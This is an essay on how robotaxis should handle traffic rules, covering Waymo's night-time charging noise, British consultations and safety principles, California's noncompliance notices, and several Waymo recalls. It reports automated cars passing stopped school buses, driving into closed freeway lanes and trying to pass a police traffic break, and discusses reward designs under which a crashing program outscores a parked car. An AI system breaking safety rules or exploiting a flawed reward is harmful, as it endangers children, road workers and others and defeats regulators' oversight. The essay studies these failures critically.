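Waymo woke people in San Francisco and Santa Monica who were neither riding in its cars nor driving, cycling or walking near them. A driver can brake for a pushy robotaxi and a pedestrian can step back, but someone in bed can do little except close the window. Waymo also wouldn't learn from crash reports or passenger ratings that it had kept its neighbours awake.

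Those neighbours had to draw attention to the problem themselves, which took time and sometimes brought further burdens. Paula Achter, who works from home in Santa Monica, said in a sworn declaration that the charging lots had made her adjust her sleeping. A judge then ruled that Waymo's lawyers could question her under oath and that she must hand over relevant documents, according to MyNewsLA's *Judge* (2026). Such demands are a normal part of a lawsuit, but they might discourage other people from complaining.

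Waymo argues that its night service also benefits people on the road. After the July ruling, it said the restriction could limit a safer form of transport during some of the most dangerous hours to travel. This argument is serious because a robotaxi may replace a drunk or tired driver, but it supports offering rides at night more than charging cars beside people's bedrooms. City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026) reports that Phillips found Waymo could still serve Santa Monica overnight with cars it had charged during the day.

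San Francisco's honking was much easier to fix than the disturbance in Santa Monica, because no law required the honks and Waymo gave up almost nothing by stopping them. Waymo can make its cars quieter in Santa Monica, but it would have to move the work elsewhere or do it at other hours to end the disturbance completely.

Other cities have started to consider where these sites should go. In August 2026, the council in nearby Culver City considered a 45-day halt on new fleet facilities, partly to avoid Santa Monica's problems. The proposal failed with two votes in favour, one against and one abstention, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Council Refuses Moratorium on AV Fleet Facilities* (2026). The following month, San Diego's council unanimously urged the state to give cities more power over automated vehicles and to keep charging centres away from homes and schools, according to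 Infobae's *Vecinos de San Diego acusan a los robotaxis de Waymo de acaparar* (2026).

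## Public rules on when an automated car may break a traffic rule

Years before robotaxis arrived in Britain, two public bodies tried to settle when an automated car may break a traffic rule. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, and the Scottish Law Commission, which does the same for Scotland, published a consultation paper on automated vehicles in November 2018. It drew 178 responses.

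In three of the questions, the commissions asked whether a company could ever program a car to do something that the law or ordinary caution usually rules out, such as mounting the pavement (sidewalk), exceeding the speed limit, or edging through pedestrians in its way. Insurers, developers, law firms, police forces, private individuals and groups representing cyclists and disabled people replied. Because they chose to take part, the counts show how interested parties were divided and don't measure public opinion.

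### Pavements, speed limits and pedestrians

The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart published the results in a long joint analysis:

| Should a car ever be able to... | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 said yes |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 said yes |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic moving? | 124 | 46 said yes |
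| Exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances? | 123 | About 60 said never, and a similar number said sometimes |
| Edge through pedestrians, with some chance of injury? | 125 | About 60 were strongly against, and about 30 argued in favour |

Support for letting automated cars drive on the pavement was lowest when the only benefit was smoother traffic. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, opposed it in that case because traffic flow has nothing to do with public safety. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, warned of gridlock if the cars could never drive on the pavement.

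Transport Systems Catapult, a British centre for transport innovation, argued against letting automated cars swerve onto the pavement, even to avoid a collision. It said that swerving would very rarely be the best response on streets with a 30 mph limit, and that the car's sensors might miss someone coming out of a garden. It added that a firm ban would let people walk on the pavement without worrying that a car might swerve into them.

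British police guidelines suggest enforcing speed limits from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph on a 30 mph road. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety said that developers would misunderstand this margin if they programmed cars to use it. The police allow the margin because their equipment is imprecise and they want to concentrate on serious offenders, and neither reason justifies a computer driving at 35 mph. Transport Systems Catapult predicted that manufacturers competing to make their cars attractive would turn the tolerance into the new limit.

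Transport Canada, Canada's transport department, thought 5 to 10 km/h over the limit could be reasonable in mixed traffic, since differences in speed contribute to crashes. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists and found that 68% would let automated cars speed within the margin police tolerate to keep traffic flowing. Support rose to 75% for speeding to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops, and to 85% for speeding in the interests of safety. The RAC surveyed people as drivers, and they might have answered differently as parents walking to school.

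The commissions didn't rule on any of the three behaviours. They concluded that nobody could write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation, and that requiring developers to specify every response in advance would be unrealistic. They suggested a forum where developers and regulators would discuss how existing rules apply, interpret them consistently and explain to the public when a car might cross a white line or mount the pavement.

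Their model was a working group in Singapore with an independent chair. Singapore's 2019 technical standard ranks road rules, with safety as the primary objective and traffic flow as the secondary one. One of its examples is crossing double white lines to overtake an illegally parked car, much like Waymo's delivery truck example.

The commissions' final report (Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, 2022), published that January, kept the idea of a forum. Addleshaw Goddard's *Summary of Law Commission recommendations*, a law firm's guide, describes a forum that would advise the government on road rules. This was a sensible response to such divided answers, but the forum would still have to choose distances and speeds. Driverless Futures, a university research project, had told the commissions that choosing them "will not be value-free nor objective".

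### The careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must be satisfied that a self-driving car can travel "safely and legally" before it can use British roads without anyone monitoring it. A car counts as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

The Act requires the Secretary of State to write a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. British law already judges human drivers by that standard, which is higher than the standard of average driving.

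The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles. The department published the draft on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, self-driving cars should obey traffic law and speed limits, behave in ways other people understand, and be considerate around pedestrians and cyclists. The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the principles when authorising a car, and must report every year on how the whole fleet performs against them.

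The draft doesn't rank its ten principles, which could conflict. On a road where everyone drives at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, a car following the principle on speed limits would drive at 30, but a developer could argue that the principle on predictable behaviour supports driving at 35. The tenth principle mostly rules out that argument. Under it, any comparison of a car's safety with that of human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules", so a developer couldn't defend a rolling stop by showing that most drivers make one. The principle covers the evidence for a car's safety, so it doesn't directly prevent a company from training a network on ordinary, slightly unlawful driving.

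The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics, and collision figures would be available only after authorisation, too late to inform it. Officials plan instead to assess how the cars drive, with a framework based on the one driving examiners use. This is practical, but it relies heavily on a phrase that people in the department's public workshops found somewhat ambiguous.

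### A crowd that won't part

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a street beside a football ground just as a match ends and people fill the road. Most walk round the car, but a few stand talking in front of it, and the passenger wants to get home.

The standard clearly bars a robotaxi from pushing people with the car to save time, because a careful driver doesn't do that. This rules out the boldest proposal the commissions received. Charles Fox, who studies interactions between pedestrians and automated cars, argued from game theory that people would take advantage of a car unless it posed a "credible threat" to hit them or penalize them in some other way. He wanted the system programmed with a small probability of carrying out the threat.

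Fox's worry is reasonable, but his wording allows for milder consequences than a collision. Amey, an infrastructure company, suggested an alarm or a spoken warning. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, proposed spraying water ahead of the car, "for the sake of provoking debate". Apollo also distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately letting the car touch them. The commissions had blurred the two by specifying in their question that a pedestrian who stayed put would face some chance of injury, which probably strengthened the opposition.

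A careful driver might well creep forward while staying ready to stop. If a robotaxi moves at 1 metre a second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in about 43 centimetres. At 2 metres a second, it needs 1.1 metres. A developer could therefore let the car creep only when it has room to stop before reaching anyone. The charity DeafblindUK said it would accept the practice only on this condition.

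The standard doesn't specify how much more room to leave. A half-metre gap may give the car enough room to brake but still frighten someone in a wheelchair, or a blind person who can't tell whether the car will stop. The standard also doesn't specify whether the car may edge towards people who are standing still. The Freight Transport Association accepted edging towards pedestrians only where they were moving and could get past the vehicle.

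When a crowd leaving a match fills the street, one careful driver might switch off the engine and wait ten minutes, while another might inch forward as gaps open. A driving examiner could pass both. Some human drivers will wait and others will inch forward, but a robotaxi company picks one approach and its cars follow it after every match. Neither approach may be the best one, since a careful driver who knew about the match would have taken another street. Injury lawyers who replied to the consultation similarly suggested that cars should receive traffic alerts and route around crowds.

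The judgement gets harder if the crowd is threatening the passenger, as the man who trapped a Waymo in San Francisco did. The draft says a car should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, but it doesn't say how much risk to one group is justified to protect the other.

### California's notices of noncompliance

California began with an enforcement problem. Its police could write parking tickets for driverless cars but not citations for moving violations, as San Bruno's officers discovered. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman explained that the state issued those citations to a licensed person and recorded them against that person's licence, and a robotaxi has no such person.

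Assembly Bill 1777, which the governor signed in 2024, created a separate document, the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. Police have been able to issue it since 1 July 2026. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. An officer sees an alleged traffic violation and may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
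2. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration papers, or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer passes the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. If the officer marked it for priority review, because the driving seemed to put people in danger, the manufacturer has 24 hours.
4. The DMV reviews the incident and investigates if necessary.

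The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer doesn't submit a notice in time. It can do the same if the company can't fix the problem, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

California's 2026 rules also cover emergencies. Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, as CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports, and clear their cars from a designated area within two minutes of an order. These rules follow a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when Waymos stalled at junctions and blocked traffic.

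It is unclear how many notices police have issued, and no official count seems to be public. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) stated in August that California had started issuing them. This is weak evidence, because the article named no car, officer or violation and wrongly said that the DMV, rather than police, issues the notices. No notice is known to have changed how a robotaxi drives. Wheelfront, a car news site, reports that Waymo raised concerns during the rulemaking about making details of notices public. If those details stay private, outsiders will struggle to learn which violations the DMV tolerates.

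According to the same article, the Teamsters union opposed the bill, arguing that it replaced real enforcement with paperwork. Carnegie Mellon engineer Phil Koopman, however, told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, while a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns.

Waymo's parking tickets support his view on fines. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counts 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, each about seven times the 2024 total. The fines came to nearly $1 million. Much of the increase reflects a busier service, but the fines didn't stop the violations.

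Control over permits is a stronger tool, and the DMV has used it. It banned Waymo from freeways after three of the company's cars entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The article does not connect the ban to notices of noncompliance.

When an officer issues a notice that a car appeared to break a rule, the DMV reviews whether breaking it was justified. If an officer reports a Waymo for crossing a double yellow line to pass a truck, for example, the DMV has to decide whether to make Waymo change the behaviour. Either decision would in effect set a policy for every Waymo in the state, and the DMV could make it without the public hearing about it.

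### Obey, list or judge afterwards

A government could require automated cars to always obey traffic rules, list the permitted exceptions, or set a general standard and judge the driving against it afterwards.

If automated cars strictly obey traffic rules, everyone knows what to expect from them, and the choice of rules stays with people whom voters can remove. Strict obedience also stops companies from competing on how assertively their cars drive. Fox told the commissions that a carmaker whose brand is associated with "assertiveness and masculinity" had shown informal interest in programming its cars to drive that way. If a rule is pointless for automated cars, legislators can change it openly, as some American states have done with stop signs for cyclists.

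Traffic rules sometimes conflict, so a car can't always obey all of them. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, pointed out that people already accept a hierarchy of rules, such as when a driver pulls into a bus lane to let an ambulance through. London's Metropolitan Police wanted cars programmed to obey all relevant law, leaving any departure to the "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take over. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so if it had to obey every rule, it would stay behind a stopped van or in front of an ambulance until a remote operator or a police officer intervened.

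A list of exceptions resolves the conflicts that legislators can foresee. It could, for example, let a car cross a double line to pass a parked vehicle if the oncoming lane is clear for a stated distance. People could object before the rule took effect, and testers could check each condition. Tesla's seven conditions for a rolling stop were easy to criticise because they were written down, and NHTSA and the public would have benefited from seeing them before October 2020.

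Lists of permitted exceptions have gaps, and a car can apply an exception's conditions correctly only if it perceives the road correctly. The most serious concern is that a whole fleet will repeat any mistake in an exception. Suppose the software wrongly judges the road clear once in 10,000 times, and each car uses the exception five times a day. A single driver with that error rate would make one such mistake about every five and a half years, while a fleet of 4,000 cars would average two a day.

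Four thousand equally careful human drivers would also make two mistakes a day between them, so that comparison isn't quite fair. But people's mistakes are scattered, while cars with the same software tend to fail in the same place. Several of the red-light incidents in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla happened at one junction in Maryland. A shared mistake puts the people who use that junction at particular risk, but it is also easier to notice, and a single update can correct it. The worry is therefore a good reason to monitor exceptions closely and withdraw bad ones quickly, but not to rule them out altogether.

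A general standard such as "careful and competent" works best in situations that specific rules don't cover. It lets a car mount an empty pavement to avoid hitting a child without Parliament having to specify the circumstances in advance. For a similar reason, the British developer FiveAI preferred safety principles to prescriptive rules on speeding.

But a court or regulator usually applies the standard after something has gone wrong. Unlike a single human driver, a company that misjudges what is careful can repeat the behaviour thousands of times before anyone complains, particularly if it only frightens or delays people. In the meantime, each company's engineers set the policy, and two companies may set different policies for the same street.

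Richard Morris of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, suggested a partial remedy to the commissions in a personal reply. A developer would document in advance how its car should behave in difficult scenarios. If the car followed this policy and the result was unacceptable, the developer would have to change the policy. If the car didn't follow it, investigators would look for a fault.

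His proposal would work well alongside a short public list. The list could cover everyday situations, such as passing a parked van or keeping up with traffic that is slightly over the limit. A fleet repeats the company's choice most often in these situations, and regulators have enough cases to write a sensible rule. Crowds outside football grounds are rarer and more varied, so a general standard suits them better, provided the company has to write down beforehand how close its cars will get to people and how long they will wait.

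## Whether these are choices of values or failures of competence

A robotaxi that breaks a rule may have misinterpreted the traffic situation, or it may have interpreted it correctly and followed the priorities in its software. A regulator has to know which happened before it can get the behaviour corrected.

One test is whether the behaviour would remain if the car correctly recognised what is on the road, what other people are about to do, and what signs and signals mean. Tesla's rolling stop would remain, because Tesla wrote it for junctions the software judged to be empty. A car that drives into a ditch it hasn't detected would no longer do so.

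A behaviour can pass the test even if nobody wanted it. Waymo's cars honked in their San Francisco parking lot because they had correctly detected vehicles reversing towards them, but the company hadn't expected so much honking and soon changed the software. It therefore also helps to ask whether the company defends the behaviour once it knows about it. Waymo does defend crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck. The answer isn't conclusive, since a company may drop a behaviour it likes when a regulator objects, as Tesla did with the rolling stop.

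Some commentators have linked Waymo's recent violations to its more assertive driving. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* suggests that changes meant to make the cars drive confidently may have led to rash behaviour. Readers can use Waymo's recall filings to check this for some of the incidents.

### Stopped school buses

In 2025, Waymos in Austin and Atlanta drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then set off while a student was still crossing the street.

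Waymo explained the fault in the form it filed to recall the software, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It developed in four steps:

1. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. On 20 August 2025, it released software that used a different method to predict what other road users would do.
3. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle.
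4. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

These violations began when the software wrongly predicted that a school bus stopped for children was about to move, and therefore that the Waymo was in its way. Perfect recognition would probably prevent most of them. But by Waymo's description, the old software could still have driven past the school bus if the Waymo really had been blocking another vehicle, such as a city bus behind it, because the software could rank clearing the way above staying put.

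Waymo corrected that ranking, telling NHTSA that the new software no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of waiting for a school bus. Engineers probably wrote a sensible rule about buses and didn't foresee how the car would behave beside one that was letting children off. It's hard to believe that anyone at the company had decided a bus's timetable mattered more than a child in the road.

The link with assertive driving has some basis but is weak. The first known case happened on 22 September 2025, around the time people in San Francisco were noticing Waymos driving more assertively. The rule about buses also resembles Waymo's reason for crossing a yellow line, since both concern not obstructing others. However, the cars moved off to make way for a bus, not to save their passengers time.

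How Waymo should respond to the fault was also a question of values. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. Austin's school district had asked it to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Better recognition can't settle whether Waymo should stop at those times, because that depends on how much service it should give up to protect children from a fault it may not have fully fixed.

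Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The human rate is a reasonable guide to how dangerous the fault was but a poor guide to whether the behaviour was acceptable, because a robotaxi isn't justified in breaking the law around school buses just because many people do.

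It is still unclear whether the fix worked. The Austin district listed at least five more violations after Waymo told it about the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, though some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the recall because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

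Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. If the update did correct the ranking, something else caused them. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on a news aggregator, says that in January 2026 a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, the decisive mistake in that case was the remote worker's.

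### Closed freeway lanes

In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The other seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May by driving between the cones. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June and described the incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

The Phoenix cars drove past ramp closure signs that they had not recognised, so these incidents were failures of competence. The Bay Area incidents are harder to classify, because Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone.

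Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead and the lane to its right is closed off by cones with a gap between them. A car that hasn't recognised the closure may steer through the gap because the lane looks free. A car that has recognised it may do the same because its software scores the lorry as the worse hazard. That could be the right decision if the car can't stop in time, but not if it can. Only the second car would still enter the closed lane if its recognition were perfect.

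Even a passenger may not be able to tell whether a car's behavior reflects a choice of values or a failure of competence. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes Elliot Slade's account of a trip in May. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and then the car sped up. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car could have accelerated because it detected an ordinary open road, or because it was moving away from something it had classified as a hazard.

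Waymo's remedy dealt with both possible causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them a higher priority relative to other freeway hazards. Waymo first described the remedy on 17 June as software improvements and extra operating protocols, and told NHTSA about these specific changes only in an amended filing on 2 July.

The remedy also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The recognition test is limited here because real cars are often unsure. If a car slows whenever it is 20% confident that it has entered a zone, it will often slow unnecessarily, which delays the drivers behind and may lead one of them to hit it. Raising the threshold to 80% would make this less common, but the car would sometimes pass workers at full speed. Better sensors make uncertain cases rarer, but someone still has to choose the threshold for the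 rest.

An earlier recall shows the same problem more clearly. In May 2026, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars detected the water, but the software then allowed too much risk.

### The traffic break and the freeway ban

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but its cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. On 5 November, three drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars drive slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. Officers were clearing debris from the road ahead, according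 to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. They used several vehicles to block the Waymo, which eventually stayed back with the other traffic.

No explanation has been published for the car's behaviour in the video, which looks clearly impatient. The software may have classified the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake, or identified them as police without understanding the manoeuvre. Both would be recognition failures on the broad definition used here. It may instead have understood that it should stay behind but given more weight to making progress. Only this last possibility would count as a choice of values under the test, and it seems the least likely.

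Human drivers don't always understand a traffic break either. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, says his first one confused him, but he slowed down because he figured that a police officer swerving around with the lights on probably didn't want to be passed. A less assertive Waymo might also have stayed back without recognizing the traffic break. An assertive style can therefore make a recognition failure more dangerous even when it didn't cause the failure, because it affects how the car drives when it can't interpret the situation.

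On 11 November, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These conditions concern competence, and the DMV didn't publicly ask Waymo to make its cars less assertive.

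Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides nationwide the same day, including those in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026). Engadget reported that Waymo called the recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology.

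One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of the filings, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. In press accounts, the company attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances, an explanation too vague to apply the recognition test to. All the cars had received the June remedy, so that remedy either didn't fully correct the earlier fault or didn't cover this one.

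The other recall concerns police directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo stopped for an officer on 8 May 2026, but cross-traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. This was a failure of competence, because a car that interpreted the officer's signal correctly would have waited until the officer released it. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, the same day as the traffic break.

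### The case for counting crashes

Some people would deny that choosing a driving style involves values, even where the style was clearly chosen. They would say that a good style is simply the one with the fewest crashes, and that finding it is a job for engineers. Waymo's David Margines came close to this position when he defended more humanlike driving by saying that the company's data showed it was safer.

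There are good reasons for this view. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers all want fewer crashes. Crashes are also easier to count than discourtesy, and many arguments about how a car should behave are really predictions about what will cause a crash. Suryana and colleagues call decisions about avoiding a crash ethically straightforward, because everybody involved benefits, and reserve the term "ethically ambiguous" for everyday situations in which people's interests conflict.

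Research on training driving programs also shows how often a bad outcome comes from a design error that nobody wanted. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards, or scores that a program learns to maximize, that researchers had used to train such programs. They devised eight simple checks and found flaws in nearly all the rewards.

One of the checks is to calculate how often a car could crash before it scored worse than a parked one. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for every kilometre driven and takes away 100 for a crash, while a parked car scores zero. A program that crashes once every 200 kilometres earns 200 points and loses 100 over that distance, so it scores higher than staying parked. No sensible engineer would want that car on the road, but the problem is easy to miss without doing the calculation.

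Waymo's rule about priority vehicles seems to have been a mistake of this kind. Engineers can find such mistakes by testing, and they don't need a public debate to agree that a robotaxi shouldn't drive past a school bus to avoid delaying the bus.

Those on the other side of the dispute accept this, but argue that even if engineers could predict every crash, someone would still have to decide how to divide risk and delay between people, and when to follow driving custom instead of the law. The parked-car check supports them too. It can show that one crash every 200 kilometres is absurd, but not how many kilometres of useful travel would justify one crash.

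### Equal totals, different victims

Suppose a company can choose between two driving styles and knows exactly how many people each will injure over 100 million miles. All the injuries are equally serious, and all the numbers are invented:

| | Patient style | Assertive style |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars that hit the robotaxi from behind | 45 | 25 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 15 | 35 |
| Total injured | 60 | 60 |

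The assertive style also makes the average trip 20 seconds shorter. If each injury comes from a separate crash, the two styles cause the same number of crashes, so someone who only counts crashes might choose the assertive style for its shorter trips. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so the shorter trips would save its passengers about 144,000 hours a year.

But pedestrians and cyclists would suffer 20 more injuries, while most of the time saved would go to other people. That seems unfair, especially as some of the drivers who hit the patient car were following too closely. A child in the back seat of one of those cars, though, did nothing wrong. More crash data couldn't settle this, because the example already includes all of it.

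The problem remains even if the totals aren't exactly tied. If the assertive style injured 23 people in cars instead of 25, its total would fall to 58. A company following the rule of fewest crashes would then have to choose that style, even though sparing 22 people in cars would mean injuring 20 more pedestrians and cyclists.

A defender of the rule could improve it by counting harm instead of crashes. Cars tend to injure pedestrians more seriously than the occupants of other cars, so this might well favour the patient style. But the developer would need to decide how many broken wrists are as bad as a death, and the rule would still not account for who benefits from the risk and who could have avoided it.

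The example also shows that people who see these as choices of values can exaggerate how often values decide the matter. A third style that injured 20 people in cars and 10 pedestrians and cyclists would be better for both groups than the assertive style, and it would be better than the patient style too. Finding it would do more good than arguing at length over the first two. The review of 78 serious Waymo crashes suggests that such improvements exist, since the company's clearest mistakes concerned where its cars stopped. Developers should look for these improvements first. Once they run out, the choice between the remaining styles is about values, and developers should not hide who made it by calling it tuning.

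Whether a car obeys the law can matter even when it makes no difference to safety. Two driving styles could injure the same people equally often, though one keeps to the speed limit and the other goes 5 mph over it. Crash counts would then give no reason to care which style a company chose. Someone who thinks companies should obey the same rules as everyone else would still have a reason to care, and so would a legislator who wants traffic laws to be taken seriously.

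California's ban shows that a regulator can act without waiting for crashes. The incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Preventing future crashes is probably a large part of the DMV's reasoning, and someone who only counts crashes could support the ban for that reason. But a closed lane also lets people work without watching for traffic, and a robotaxi that drives through it undermines that protection even if it misses everyone.

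### What experts count as a reason

The interviews by Suryana and colleagues are some evidence of what specialists think a car should take into account. The researchers approached 35 experts and interviewed 18 of them, 12 from universities and six from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel.

The experts answered a questionnaire during a video call, while the interviewer said as little as possible. They first described what an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre and which moral aspects mattered. Then they watched a video of the car behind the cyclist and said what they thought would happen. The researchers coded each answer separately, compared their results and settled disagreements by discussion.

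They sorted the experts' answers into 13 categories of reasons. Some, such as minimising risk, fit the view that crashes are what matters, but others don't, including fairness, obedience to traffic law, courtesy, passenger comfort and emissions. One expert said that pedestrians and people in vehicles should receive the same consideration. The two styles above tie if this means counting every injury equally, but not if it means giving both groups a similar level of risk.

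The experts also disagreed about local driving habits. One wanted cars to adapt to local habits about who yields, while another wanted them to uphold the legal standard where those habits are unsafe. Both positions are reasonable, but a developer can't follow both at a junction where most drivers roll through the stop sign.

Drawing on the cyclist case, the researchers propose that a car should be able to depart from the letter of the law when obeying it would undermine "key values". Waymo gives a similar explanation for crossing a yellow line. The proposal doesn't specify which values are key, or how much delay justifies breaking a rule.

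The study shows that specialists can name many reasons besides avoiding crashes. It is weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted, because one of the opening questions asked directly about moral aspects and the researchers' framework already had a category for moral reasons. Some of the 13 categories also rest on a single expert. Even if all 18 experts had agreed that driving styles involve values, they could have been wrong, so the example of the two styles is a better argument for that view than a count of experts.

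### Copying the drivers nearby

A developer might hope to avoid these decisions by having the car do what everyone around it does. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, designed such a car. It scores its possible plans roughly like this:

score = ordinary driving score − β × (difference from the other cars' average ÷ variance among the other cars)

The car makes this comparison separately for features such as speed and direction, and for groups such as the cars in its lane. β sets how much copying matters overall. Variance measures how much the other cars differ from each other, and the car copies them less when variance is higher. If three cars are driving at 74, 75 and 76 mph, their speeds have a variance of 1. If they are driving at 60, 75 and 90 mph, the average is the same but the variance is 225, which makes the pull towards 75 mph 225 times weaker.

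Landolfi and Dragan tried the design in four simulated situations:

| What the other cars do | What the copying car does | Without copying |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve round a stalled car it can't see | Swerves too | Crashes |
| Move over for an ambulance | Moves over too | Fails to yield |
| Drive slightly above the speed limit | Speeds up, but stays slower than they are | Keeps to the limit |
| Leave the freeway | Takes the wrong exit | Stays on its route |

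The recognition test separates these cases well. A car that recognised everything would avoid the stalled car without copying other drivers, and it wouldn't mistake three drivers' ordinary exit for a warning. But perfect recognition wouldn't settle whether it should speed with the others. By following the same formula, the car makes up for a failure of competence in the first case and breaks the law in the third, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

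The researchers then surveyed people about the two kinds of car. Participants preferred the copying car when they saw that it could prevent a collision, and would tolerate mistakes such as a wrong exit. They still preferred it when the researchers left out the collision, so that its remaining advantages were mainly social. This was true whether they imagined themselves as passengers or as other drivers.

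That is useful evidence that people on the road like a car that fits in. It is weaker evidence on whether the car should speed, because participants judged several behaviours together in simulated scenes. Passengers and other drivers also gain the most from a car that keeps up with traffic, so someone imagining themselves on a crossing might have answered differently.

Copying other drivers might have helped with Waymo's traffic break, since they were staying behind the patrol cars. But it could also make a robotaxi more likely to pass a school bus where human drivers do, and it could spread a mistake through a fleet. Landolfi and Dragan suggest that cars might copy other automated cars when they can't communicate with them directly. If one Waymo entered a closed lane by mistake, though, the next two might treat that as evidence that the lane was open.

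### Filling the gaps in an instruction

The rule about priority vehicles was a good one that lacked an exception, so the school-bus fault doesn't fit neatly under either bad values or bad recognition. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective that a designer gives an AI system to a contract, which can never cover every situation the parties will meet.

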